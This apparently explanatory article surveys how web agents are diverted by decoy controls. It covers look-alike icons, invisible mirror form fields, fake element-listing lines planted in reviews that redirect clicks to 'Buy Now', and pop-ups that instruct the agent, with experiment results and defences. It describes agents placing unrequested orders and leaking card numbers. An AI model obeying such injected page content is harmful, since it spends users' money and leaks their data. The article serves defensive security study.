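# Decoy controls and web agents: how misleading buttons, frames and pop-ups divert an agent, and how limits on sites and outcomes help

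## How does a web agent decide what to click, and why can the wrong control look right?

A web agent is a language model that carries out a user's task in a browser by reading web pages and clicking, typing and navigating. The code around the model, called the harness, shows it each page and performs the actions it outputs. Some agents are built into a browser, as in Perplexity's Comet, while others, such as the open-source Browser Use, control an ordinary browser from outside. Agents often work in sessions where the user is already logged in, so clicking the wrong button can spend the user's money or send out their data.

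A decoy control appears to advance the user's task but does something else. A shop's page may carry advertisements, pop-up offers and reviews by strangers alongside its own controls, and some of this material imitates the next step in the visitor's task. People have long had to deal with decoys such as fake download buttons. Web agents encounter these too, along with newer decoys containing text addressed to the agent.

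For example, a user asks an agent to buy one blue mug for at most $15 from shop.example. The agent has put the mug in the basket and reached the order page, where four things affect what it clicks next.

| On the page | Who supplied it | What happens if the agent goes along with it |
|---|---|---|
| The "Place order" button | shop.example | The shop sells the user the mug, as the user asked |
| An advertisement reading "Continue to checkout" | ads.example | The browser leaves for a page of the advertiser's choosing |
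| A modal (a box laid over the page that demands a response first) selling a protection plan | shop.example | The plan goes on the bill, perhaps taking it past the limit |
| A customer review written to mislead the agent | Another customer | Nothing, unless the model acts on the review's words and clicks something else |

### One step of an agent

An agent works in a series of similar steps. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes them for agents that work from screenshots. The model receives a screenshot and returns one or more actions. The harness runs them in order and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle continues until the model returns no more actions. An action can contain very little information. The sample click in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* consists of the words "left click" and two coordinates, 640 and 60. For agents that read text, *What It Is, Not What It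 Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the harness attaches an identifier to every element and the model outputs something like "click 1582".

On the mug page, the harness captures the page, and the model compares it with the task and selects an action, such as placing the order. Grounding then maps that action to one element or one point on the screen, and the harness performs the click.

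*SafeGround* (2026) defines a model that grounds instructions in screenshots as a function f that takes a screenshot x and an instruction q and returns a point, f(x, q) = y. The point is correct if it lies inside B, the region that the target element covers, and wrong otherwise. But B is available only in test data, where someone has marked the right answer. On a live page the harness gets only y, because current models of this kind return no estimate of their own confidence. The harness therefore can't distinguish a high-confidence click from one that settled a near-tie between two buttons.

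The harness still has to work out which element lies at the point. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) describes one method, in which the model draws a box around its target. Because the box may miss by a few pixels or enclose several candidates, the harness takes its centre, goes through the elements stacked there from front to back, and stops at the first one a user could interact with. If that element has the expected label, the harness accepts the point. This check catches aiming errors, but it cannot catch a decoy, because if the model chooses a fake "Continue to checkout" button, the label still matches.

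Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its advice on faulty clicks. When clicks all land to one side, the model and the harness are usually working with different image sizes. Clicks that narrowly miss tend to involve very small targets, such as checkboxes. When the model clicks the wrong element, the likely causes are an instruction that fits several submit-like buttons, similar elements near the target, or an interface too complex for one instruction. Better image handling addresses the first two faults, but decoys exploit the third, in which the model clicks accurately on the wrong element.

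### What each view of the page leaves out

As Iqbal points out, harnesses usually show agents a page through views made for other purposes: screenshots for people, the DOM for scripts and the accessibility tree for assistive technology.

The DOM is the browser's tree of all elements on a page, which scripts can read and change. Text drawn from it gives the model the fullest view of the page, including tags, attributes and often the address behind a link. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) calls the raw DOM impractical for realistic web applications because of its length, so harness builders trim it and must decide what to leave out. The text contains little information about how the page looks. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) notes that it can expose content that is hidden, off-screen or visually played down for a human visitor. A sentence that no shopper would see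 can therefore reach the model looking much like any other. Harness builders still have a reason to keep the extra material, because in the experiments of *Read More, Think More* (2026), more capable models made better use of HTML than weaker ones.

The accessibility tree is a shorter tree of roles and names, made for screen readers. *Snapshots*, a page in the documentation for the widely used browser-automation tool Playwright, shows that a model given this tree gets one line per element, with its role, its name and a reference such as e12. "Place order" would appear as a button. The advertisement would appear as a link named "Continue to checkout" with a reference like f1e12, where f1 means the first frame on the page. The prefix shows that the link is in a different document, but not that the document comes from ads.example.

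The tree drops most of a page's layout and styling, and some of its function. Iqbal notes that it omits hidden form fields, which the browser still submits with the form. *Building Browser Agents* reports that many real sites also fall short of accessibility standards because their developers never put in the extra work. A real button may then have no usable name in the tree, which would make an agent more likely to choose a clearly labelled decoy beside it.

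A screenshot comes closest to what a person sees. Kang and colleagues list OpenAI's Operator, the computer-use agents built on Claude and Gemini, and the open-source Skyvern among the agents that use screenshots. A screenshot doesn't show where a link leads, and it shows where one party's document ends and another's begins only if the page draws a border there. It also shows only the part of the page inside the window, so an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can choose a button further down, while an agent reading text may already have considered that button.

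A set-of-mark screenshot puts a number on each clickable element, so the model can name a number instead of guessing coordinates. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, report that in practice harnesses often send the accessibility tree along with this screenshot. Advertisements are clickable too, so they get numbers just as the "Place order" button does.

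Playwright describes its references as exact and screen coordinates as approximate. That is a fair description of how each method delivers a click, but the model can still pick the wrong reference.

None of these views, as harnesses normally build them, shows who supplied an element or what it can do, and both facts matter for decoys. Iqbal writes that once a harness has turned the page into text, a third party's advertisement and the site's own checkout button are "both just text". In his crawl of popular sites, he found a "Buy Now" button that an advertiser's script had created inside a site's own document. It had the role and name of an ordinary button but sat inside an advertising link. In a screenshot or an accessibility tree, it would appear to be the shop's.

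Kang and colleagues built two test pages with the same layout and the same button labelled "submit", but only one page submitted the visitor's input. An agent can't tell them apart from appearance and label alone before it clicks.

### How a script handles the same page

Scripts automated browsers long before language models did, and they choose what to click differently. A script's author writes a locator, which is a rule for finding an element, such as "the button named Place order". Playwright's *Locators* explains that its locators are strict, so if an action needs one element and two match, the tool raises an error and clicks neither, even if one of them is invisible. If nothing matches, the step fails. In both cases the script stops, and its author has to look at the page.

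When several elements match, agents pick one instead of stopping, partly because their developers tell them to. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) reproduces a prompt that presents a page's elements as a multiple-choice question and instructs the model, if several options match, to look again and "choose the most likely one". The prompt for UGround, a model trained for grounding, is reprinted in *Generalist Scanner Meets Specialist Locator* (2025) and similarly instructs the model to infer the most relevant element if the description is unclear or ambiguous. This is sensible because users want agents to work on pages that nobody has scripted, and an agent that stopped at every near-duplicate would finish very little. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) says this adaptability separates agents from script-based tools such as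 Selenium and Puppeteer, but also exposes them to being steered by the content of a page.

An agent can, however, handle some site changes that break a script. Locators that depend on the structure of the page break when the site changes that structure, which is why Playwright advises against them. If shop.example renames its "Place order" button "Buy now", a script looking for the old label fails, but an agent would carry on.

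Loose locators can also hit decoys. A text locator can match part of a string, so one that looks for "checkout" would match "Continue to checkout" if the advertisement sat in the shop's own document. The script is less likely to hit an advertisement inside a frame, because it has to enter frames explicitly. A script's author can also turn off strictness by asking for the first or second match, and Playwright's documentation warns that such a script may click an unintended element once the page changes. Even a strict locator does not check who made the button. It looks up the element again for every action, so if a third party's code had replaced "Place order" with another button of the same name, the locator would find the replacement and the author's script would click it.

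### Action ambiguity

Strictness is a way of refusing to act under action ambiguity, when several controls on a page plausibly fit the next step. Such ambiguity is common even without an attacker. *ConClick* (2026) tested several grounding models on five datasets and found that choosing the wrong element was the dominant error for each model. The models also tended to make the same mistake. Among test examples that at least two models got wrong, 55% to 79%, depending on the dataset, had a distractor that more than one model selected. Among those that at least five models got wrong, 13% to 28% had a distractor that five or more selected.

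Such agreement suggests that something on the screen attracts models in general, rather than just one. If so, a decoy's designer may not need to know which model will visit. These datasets contained no deliberate decoys, however, so they cannot be used to test this.

Choosing the right control is hard partly because the same label can mean different things in different places. *HATS* (2026), a paper on training data for agents, classifies this as a type of semantic ambiguity and gives the example of a "+" button that creates a folder on one screen and adds a contact on another.

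There is no standard vocabulary yet for what diverts an agent. *Caution for the Environment* (2024) uses the term "environmental distractions". It divides what the agent perceives at each moment into content that is useful for the goal and irrelevant content that may suggest another target, and it sorts possible actions into gold (correct), distracted and other. On the mug page, clicking "Place order" would be gold and clicking the advertisement would be distracted. Wu and colleagues call the misleading material "inducement contexts" and treat the problem as social engineering. Anthropic refers to deceptive UI elements, and other terms include "context deception" and "deceptive interfaces". These terms overlap but are not synonyms, because deception implies intent and an environmental distraction can be accidental.

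Wu and colleagues also grade how far the offered action departs from the user's goal: −1 if it conflicts with the goal, 0 if it seems consistent but overreaches, and +1 if it is what the user wanted. Their example of the middle grade is an agent that completes a survey, as asked, but gives away sensitive information while doing so. The protection plan also fits the middle grade, since buying it looks like part of buying the mug. This makes it harder to reject than an offer unrelated to the task.

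### Origins, frames and injected text

Browsers keep track of whose content is whose by origin, meaning the scheme, host and port a document comes from. Documents from shop.example and ads.example have different origins. The advertisement sits on the order page in an iframe, which is a page embedded in another page and often supplied by a different party. Under the same-origin policy, code from one origin may not read or act on another origin's content. A script inside the advertisement's frame therefore cannot read the delivery address on the shop's page or press "Place order".

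The policy has a gap that predates agents. Shops routinely include scripts from other companies in their pages, and the browser attributes whatever such a script writes there to the shop. This is why the "Buy Now" button that Iqbal found appeared to belong to the shop, and such misattribution was common on the pages he crawled. For decoys, a useful definition of third-party content therefore covers anything on a page that someone other than the visited site has supplied or changed, whichever origin the browser assigns to it.

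Agents open a second gap because the harness combines the shop's content and the advertiser's into one text or image, the model reads them together, and the resulting click carries the user's authority. The advertisement still cannot press "Place order" itself, but its content can lead the agent to press it. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that has authority and uses it for a party that has none. Iqbal quotes the browser maker Brave, which says that once an agent follows instructions in such content, the same-origin policy becomes "effectively useless". Other safeguards weaken because they depend on a person doing the clicking and looking. For example, browsers block certain operations, such as opening pop-up windows, until the user does something on the page, and they show the site's origin in the address bar.

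The misleading review relies on indirect prompt injection, which is text placed in content the agent reads and written so that the model acts on it. Websites have long removed runnable code from visitors' posts to prevent attacks. A review in ordinary sentences contains no code, so it passes this filter, and it does harm only when a model treats its sentences as instructions. Injected text can also appear as a control. OpenAI warns of interface elements made to look like messages from the user or the system, and tells developers that instructions found on screen never count as the user's permission. That rule is right, but if developers put it only in the model's instructions, the model must apply it without other safeguards to a page that mixes the reviewer's words with the shop's.

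A decoy can also work without injection. An advertisement reading "Continue to checkout" looks like a plausible next click, and it contains no instructions meant to override the user's.

### Who puts a decoy on the page

The site itself may mislead the agent. At one extreme, the whole site is a fraud. Iqbal describes a test in which Comet was asked to order an Apple Watch from a counterfeit Walmart shop. Sometimes the agent entered the stored address and card number and bought the watch within seconds, without checking with the user. More commonly, the site belongs to a genuine business that designs its pages to steer people into choices they did not intend, which the literature calls a dark pattern. The protection plan may count as one, depending on how hard the shop makes it to decline.

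Advertisers and other third parties form a second group. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker can buy an advertising slot, or exploit a flaw in the site to run a script that alters the page. Wu and colleagues add compromised widgets on otherwise harmless sites. The shop may not know about this, and the company whose script delivers the decoy may be honest too, if it is only passing on a promotional note written by someone else.

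Attackers who can only post content, such as reviews, comments or messages, usually cannot add a working button to a shop's page, so they have to persuade the agent to use one that is already there. Iqbal calls this an outbound attack, while in an inbound attack the attackers offer their own elements as bait. He reports that hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments have already led deployed agents to leak users' one-time login codes and credit card numbers. Messages give attackers another option, because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, a phishing email can contain a clickable image that acts as a decoy.

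An agent can click the wrong control even when nobody has planted a decoy. *SHIELDA* (2025), a catalogue of agent failures, lists clicking a neighbouring or similar button when the correct one is present. In one of its cases, an agent on a shopping task was supposed to open a product category by clicking its image, but it clicked a nearby "favorite" icon instead and never recovered. A filter that searches pages for hostile text would have found nothing wrong with that page.

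## How do fake and look-alike buttons draw the agent's click?

An agent can click the wrong control through three kinds of error. In an error of seeing, the model chooses the right control but returns a point outside it. In an error of meaning, the model mistakes the wrong element for the right one, as when an agent on the mug page takes the advertisement's "Continue to checkout" for the shop's next step. In an error of reference, the model describes one control but outputs the number of another.

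*Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) stages an error of seeing. A script took a screenshot of a security team's dashboard and swapped the pictures of two buttons, "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials", without moving the real buttons. A model that saw the altered screenshot and meant to acknowledge an alert would give the coordinates of the real admin button, and the script hit that button when it clicked there. No model took part, so the demonstration doesn't show how often one would be fooled. The attacker also has to alter the screenshot on its way from the screen to the model, which an advertiser or a reviewer normally can't do, so decoys on web pages mostly have to work through meaning or reference instead.

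### Visible look-alikes

The simplest decoy is an extra, visible control on the screen. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested such decoys in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, using a method they call semantic-level UI element injection. A program pastes ordinary interface icons onto a screenshot, and the researchers check whether the model's click moves off the target. Unlike pop-ups that address the agent, the icons contain no instructions. They also contain nothing harmful, so a filter for hostile content has nothing to detect.

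Each test starts with a screenshot, an instruction for a single step, and the box around the correct element. A vision-language model called the editor proposes up to three icons, with a description and a position for each. A second program finds the closest match for each in a large pool of icons cut from real apps and websites, resizes it and pastes it into the screenshot. A pasted icon may not overlap the correct element by more than a set amount or resemble it too closely, so the attack can't succeed by hiding that element or duplicating it exactly. The model under test then receives the altered screenshot and returns a click.

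The editor makes three of these attempts in each round. If none moves the click off the target, the program generally keeps the icons from the attempt whose click landed furthest from the target's centre, and the next round adds more. The search ends at the first success or after five rounds.

Yang and colleagues tested 19 models from eight families on 885 examples from mobile, desktop and web interfaces. Two specialist models had answered all the examples correctly before the researchers added any icons. For each other model, the researchers dropped the examples it got wrong on the clean screenshot. As a control, they pasted random icons at random places that didn't touch the target. The table shows the share of examples in which at least one altered screenshot moved the click off the target.

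| Model | Random icons, up to 15 | Chosen icons, first round | Chosen icons, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 7% | 22% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 8% | 11% | 29% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 9% | 13% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8% | 13% | 32% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 8% | 13% | 33% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 17% | 17% | 40% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 23% | 23% | 52% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23% | 24% | 52% |

These figures count an attack as successful if any one of several attempts works. Over five rounds, the attacker can try up to 15 altered screenshots. A real page shows the agent one version, so the 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is not its chance of misclicking on a single visit. Even the first-round figure of 7% covers three attempts.

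A click can miss the target without landing on a decoy, so Yang and colleagues also counted clicks that landed on a pasted icon. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked a pasted icon in 15% of examples and missed the target in 22%. Most of its failures therefore included a click on the decoy, which suggests that it mistook the decoy for the right control. The remaining misses are harder to classify. They were rarely slips of aim, at least in the five models for which the researchers measured distance, because the typical wrong click landed at least 200 pixels from the target's centre.

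The control with random icons also helps separate the two effects. After the first success on an example, the researchers continued and recorded the later attempts. UI-TARS missed the target in 58% of those attempts, whether the icons were chosen or random. Some examples are evidently so fragile that almost any clutter makes the model miss. But the model clicked on a chosen icon in 23% of the later attempts and on a random one in less than 1%, so a well-chosen look-alike can also determine where the click goes.

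Appearance seems to matter more than position. When the researchers kept the editor's descriptions but placed the icons at random, the attack's success rate fell only from 33% to 27% on UI-TARS and from 52% to 45% on GUI-Owl-7B. In an early pilot of about 20 examples, icons that looked unrelated to the target had almost no effect wherever they were placed. The editor's instructions include several ways to create confusion, such as spreading near-copies of the target along a toolbar or copying the underline that marks the open tab onto a different tab. A more capable editor also designs better decoys. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the editor, the success rate rose from 52% to 57% against GUI-Owl-7B and from 22% to 27% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself.

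The shared mistakes in *ConClick* suggested that a decoy's designer may not need to know which model will visit, and Yang and colleagues' results with deliberate decoys support this. They made one set of icons by searching against UI-TARS and another by searching against GUI-Owl-7B, and the two sets diverted Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 22.2% and 21.9% of examples. UI-TARS was diverted slightly more often by the icons made for GUI-Owl-7B (34%) than by those made for it (33%). An attacker could therefore test decoys on a small local model and expect much of their effect to carry over to other models. However, the two source models are similar in size and purpose, so the close match between the two sets is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources had been very different.

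Several features of the test favoured the attacker. The editor knew the exact instruction and position of the target. Someone who designs an advertisement for a checkout page knows neither, but can easily guess that most visitors there want to pay. The models also made single clicks on still pictures. On a live page, the look-alike would be an element with a role, a name and perhaps a link address, and an agent that also reads the page's text might notice a difference. The results apply most directly to agents that work from screenshots alone.

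### Copies with a hidden message

A decoy can also copy a control already on the page, and the copy can be invisible. In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) built an early attack of this kind, which they named the environmental injection attack. Their decoys were mostly form fields, meant to make an agent type the user's personal data into them. Copying would also work with a button, but the numbers below are for fields.

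The agent they attacked, SeeAct, acts in two stages. First, the model uses only the screenshot to describe the next action in words, such as entering the recipient's name in the name field. Then it also receives a list of elements from the page's code and picks the one that fits its description.

In the variant called mirror injection, the attacker duplicates the field that the agent is about to fill, including its style and naming. In an attribute such as the aria-label, which holds a text label for screen readers, the attacker adds a sentence presenting the copy as the proper place for the data. The copy is fully transparent, so the screenshot looks almost unchanged. Once the agent has stopped typing for one second, a script sends the text to the attacker and deletes the copy. The agent then continues with its task.

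Liao and colleagues tested this on 177 steps from Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks on real websites, using saved pages and invented personal data. They counted an attack as successful when the agent chose the injected field and typed the right data into it. With GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of that period, a copy placed just above the real field succeeded in 70% of steps, compared with 25% just below it and 4% at the bottom of the page. The researchers attribute this partly to the model reaching the upper copy before the original.

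They compared mirror injection with form injection, which adds a new form instead of a copy. A form with the persuasive sentence in its text reached 67% just above the real field and 66% just below it. Averaged over all positions, it did better than mirror injection, at 45% against 38%. Mirror injection produced the highest single result, but only when the copy was in the right position.

The strongest of the three models was also the most vulnerable. GPT-4V completed 78% of the steps correctly without an attack, while the weakest model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Llava, completed 10%. Mirror injection's success rate on the weakest model never exceeded 9%. Liao and colleagues see this as a sign that capable models are easier to attack. But the way success is measured explains part of the pattern, because an attack counts only if the agent types the right data, which a weak model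 can rarely do.

The two stages of SeeAct make it possible to locate the error. The copy was invisible, so the first stage worked normally and the model described the right action. In the second stage, the model found two fields that fitted the description and chose the copy. The harness then typed into the element the model had chosen. Neither the aim nor the number was at fault, so this is an error of meaning that arises entirely in the step from intention to element.

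A second experiment confirms this division. Liao and colleagues tried to make the agent type in the user's whole request, which may reveal travel plans or other private matters. They never succeeded with invisible elements, because the first stage detected nothing unusual and continued to specify the ordinary data. When they made the injected form faintly visible, at 20% opacity, GPT-4V entered the full request in up to 16% of steps, while the other two models never did.

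The 70% figure is better evidence of how easily a copy diverts a model than of a new loss to the user. The attack assumes that the attacker can change the site's own page, either through a contaminated code library or as a dishonest developer. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker could use an ordinary malicious script to steal what a visitor types into the genuine fields. The 16% figure concerns the full request, which is the only thing such a script couldn't steal, because nobody types it on the page.

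Simple defences did little. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, flagged none of the altered pages because the persuasive sentence is plain language with no malicious code. Liao and colleagues also tried three warnings in the agent's instructions, telling it to avoid elements that don't normally appear on websites, but the attack's success rates barely changed. A harness could drop every fully transparent element, but legitimate sites use them too, for example when a menu fades in.

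A later paper, *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (2025), explains why a copy is so hard to recognise from the page's code. SeeAct faces two input fields with slightly different attributes, and an odd name or extra label may only reflect careless web design. According to the paper, the only reliable method is to match each candidate with the screenshot. That should expose a transparent copy, but it would not help against a plainly visible decoy. The paper counts a defence as successful when the agent answers that none of the options fits, which protects the data but also leaves the user's form empty.

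Iqbal notes that an element's tag doesn't always show what the element does, because an added role can turn a generic container into a button and a script can define the behaviour of a custom element. His system therefore labels each element by what it can do, using its attributes, surrounding elements and computed style as well as its tag.

Other researchers have since adopted Liao and colleagues' name for a class of attacks that reach an agent through its surroundings. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) reports that recent work in this class has moved towards images, because written triggers are often easy to detect. It also criticises many existing methods for ignoring that the trigger's position and the content around it change on live pages. Position also affected copied fields in Liao and colleagues' tests on saved pages, where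 moving the copy from just above the real field to just below it cut the success rate by almost two thirds.

### Decoys that exist only in the text

Agent data injection works without adding any control to the page, visible or hidden. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that a customer review can give a real button a false description, so that the harness clicks something other than what the model selected.

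The attack exploits the numbered list of elements that many harnesses send to the model. The harness also keeps a private table that links each number to the actual element. When the model outputs a number, the harness looks it up in the table and clicks that element.

Reviews are part of the page, so they appear in the same listing. In the demonstration by Choi and colleagues, the planted review contained text formatted like another line of the listing. This false line described a button for reading more, but gave it the number that the harness had assigned to "Buy Now". The user had asked for a summary of the reviews. To see the rest of a review, the model chose the button for reading more and output the number given for it. The harness looked up that number in its unaltered table and clicked "Buy Now".

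This is an error of reference, in which the only false information was the link between a description and a number. Given what the model had read, its intention was sensible and served the user's task. The "Buy Now" button kept its own label and position, so neither inaccurate pointing nor a misleading design explains the click.

Choi and colleagues express the difference from ordinary prompt injection in a short formula. Let I stand for the instructions from the user and the developer, T for trusted data that the harness or a tool produces, such as element numbers, and U for untrusted data, such as reviews. The attacker adds some text A to U. In the usual attack, which they call instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if A belonged to the instructions:

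LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I + A, (T, U))

In agent data injection, it behaves almost as if A belonged to the trusted data:

LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T + A, U))

The instructions stay as they were in the second case, and the agent goes on doing what the user asked.

### Why escaping does not stop it

Older software has a well-tested defense against text that imitates structure, called escaping. When a visitor's input contains a character with a special function, such as a quotation mark that ends a field, the program adds a marker so that the next program reads the character as ordinary text. This works because a conventional parser follows exact rules, so an attacker's text has to match the syntax perfectly, and the added marker prevents that.

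A language model has no such rules, so it infers where one item ends and the next begins from how the text looks overall, and an escaped quotation mark still looks much like a quotation mark. Choi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 on JSON, a common format for structured data. Imitations with escaped quotation marks succeeded in 42% of cases. With other characters, including some that have no such function in JSON, the rate stayed between 36% and 43%. On web page data, where the harnesses they examined didn't escape anything, the exact marks succeeded every time and the inexact ones in 20% to 53% of cases.

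Removing every suspicious character from untrusted text works better but damages the text. On web page data, it cut the attack success rate to between 0% and 27%, depending on the model. It also reduced the models' accuracy on harmless pages from at least 98% to between 67% and 81%, because links and file paths need many of the same characters.

### Results across models and products

Choi and colleagues tested the attack on six models with 45 artificial web page cases, written in the format of the open-source agent Nanobrowser. A typical task was to give the number of the "Submit" button, and the attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's answer. As a defence, the researchers then replaced the sequential numbers with random identifiers, which they tested against an attacker who didn't know the identifier and against one who had guessed it correctly.

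| Model | Sequential numbers | Random identifiers, attacker doesn't know them | Random identifiers, attacker guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 0% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33% | 0% | 60% |

The error rates of 33.3% to 100% come from single questions about short artificial listings, and they may differ in a full browsing session. Every model tested made the error, and the rate varied widely even between models from the same company.

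Complete agents made the same mistake in the product tests. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, on Nanobrowser and on Google's Antigravity, a coding tool that can also browse. All three numbered the elements on a page in order, so an attacker who knew the page could work out the button's number in advance. Antigravity also listed the elements' coordinates, so a forged entry could send the click to a position the attacker chose. The model copied those coordinates from the false entry, though the misplaced click may look as if the model had misread the screen.

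Choi reports in *Agent Data Injection*, a July 2026 post, that a single fake review made Claude in Chrome place a one-click order when the user had asked only for a summary of the reviews. The attack still worked with Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than those in the table. Anyone with an ordinary account on a shopping site could post such a review. These product tests show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it succeeds.

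Claude in Chrome asked the user before it clicked, but the message said only that Claude wanted to click on the website, without naming the button or giving a reason. A user who had asked for a summary and expected some clicking couldn't tell that this click would buy something. In an article on a separate flaw, the security news site The Hacker News (2026) reports that the extension asks before acting by default but also has an "Act without asking" mode.

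The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Atlas gives each element a random identifier while it is running, so the reviewer can't know which one will belong to "Buy Now", and a false line with the wrong identifier doesn't work. The protection depends entirely on secrecy, as the last column of the table shows. Claude Opus 4.5 was even more easily misled by a correctly guessed random identifier than by a sequential number. Secrecy should be enough against a review posted days before the agent's visit, as long as nothing on the page can read the identifiers and pass them on.

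Random identifiers also don't stop a false entry that needs no identifier. In a second set of tests by Choi and colleagues, agents running on GPT-5.2 handled email, banking and similar tasks. Adding random tags to the field names cut the attacks' success rate from 49% to 29%. Many of the attacks that still worked added an invented item to a list, such as an extra transaction, which the agent then included in a total. A made-up product or price on a web page could similarly mislead an agent without a forged button.

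Filters that look for injected instructions missed the attack almost completely. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that checks incoming text, detected none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck, which compares the agent's actions with the user's request, flagged only 14 and identified the real cause in one of them. The formula would predict this, because the text contains no instruction to detect and the agent's actions still appear to fit the task. In the same tests, ordinary instruction injection succeeded less than 1% of the time, even without added defences.

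One defence, the strict version of CaMeL, stopped every attack in these tests. CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it. With this defence, the agent completed only 37% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 87% without it.

A simpler check might catch the false button. RunAgent SuperBrowser's comparison of labels doesn't help against a fake "Continue to checkout" button, but it should catch the error when a model means to click "Read More" and gives the number of "Buy Now", because the reviewer can't change the real button's label. Choi and colleagues did not test this check.

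The researchers reported the attack to the affected vendors before publication. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper came out. In July 2026, Choi told The Hacker News that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned" (*New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick*, 2026). The Hacker News also found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

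## Why do agents obey pop-ups and modals that address them?

A pop-up that addresses the agent contains a plainly visible instruction to click, unlike the false line in a review, which works because it contains no instruction. Experienced users close such pop-ups without much thought, but the leading models of 2024 clicked them at nearly every opportunity.

The baseline figures come from a study that Zhang and colleagues released in November 2024 and published in July 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They used "pop-up" to mean any malicious clickable image on the screen, whether or not it blocked the page.

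### The 2024 experiment

Their pop-ups had up to four parts. An attention hook in capital letters summarised the user's request. An instruction gave the agent a place to click, either as the coordinates of the pop-up's centre or as its number in a set-of-mark screenshot. A banner reading "OK" made the image look like a button. For agents that also read the accessibility tree, alternative text (the written description attached to an image) repeated the hook and the instruction.

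Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models worked on 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, and 72 easy tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that involve images. At each step, a program added a pop-up to the agent's view of the screen if it could find enough room. Clicking the pop-up had no effect.

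The averages below, over the five models, follow from the results for each model.

| Test | Steps with a pop-up on which the agent clicked it | Tasks completed without pop-ups | Tasks completed with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, plain screenshots | 93% | 15% | 3% |
| OSWorld, set-of-mark | 92% | 36% | 6% |
| VisualWebArena, set-of-mark | 73% | 53% | 46% |

Across the three tests, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one was present. Average task success fell from about 35% to 18%, a relative drop of 47%. Nearly all of this drop came from OSWorld. Most VisualWebArena tasks needed five steps or fewer out of the 30 allowed, so an agent could waste many clicks and still finish. OSWorld tasks took longer and had a limit of 15 steps.

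Clicking the pop-ups had no effect, so the fall in task success reflects only wasted steps. A real pop-up could have sent the agent to another site or started a download. In other ways, the experiment was harder for the agents than an ordinary page, because the pop-up came back at every step and the attacker knew the user's request, the pop-up's exact position and the kind of harness in use.

### Which part of the pop-up matters

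Zhang and colleagues then changed one part at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. The table shows the share of steps on which the agent clicked.

| Version of the pop-up | OSWorld, plain screenshots | OSWorld, set-of-mark | VisualWebArena, set-of-mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Hook guesses the task from the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
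| Hook is a virus warning | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Instruction says only "click here" | 11.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| Instruction gives a random place | 11.8% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Alternative text is empty | not applicable | 68.1% | 42.9% |
| Half the size | 87.4% | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| No text at all | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The last row shows that agents almost never click a box just because it is there. They respond to the words in it, and shrinking the box makes little difference as long as the words stay readable.

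On the web tasks, restating the user's request mattered most. An agent looks for the control that will advance its task, so a pop-up headed with that task looks like a likely choice. An advertisement reading "Continue to checkout" misleads agents for the same reason. When the attacker had to guess the task, the pop-up usually advertised something the user hadn't asked for, and GPT-4o clicked it on only 8.0% of steps. However, the guesses came from a single prompt to a language model that saw only what was on the screen. An attacker could easily guess that a visitor to the mug page wants to pay, so the click rate may be higher than 8.0% on pages with one obvious purpose.

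The virus warning affected agents very differently. With plain screenshots, GPT-4 Turbo clicked it almost as often as the pop-up that restated the task. Zhang and colleagues observed that the agent tended to deal with the supposed virus before returning to the user's request. Set-of-mark agents also received the warning as text, and the researchers suspect that safety training on text made them refuse. An agent may therefore click a pop-up that is irrelevant to its task because it thinks it has to clear the pop-up first.

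The instruction's effect also depended on what the agent could see. Set-of-mark agents could find the pop-up's number themselves, so "click here" worked fairly well on them. For agents that saw plain screenshots, removing the coordinates cut the rate from 93.3% to 11.3%. For these agents, the result doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can largely do without knowing the pop-up's position.

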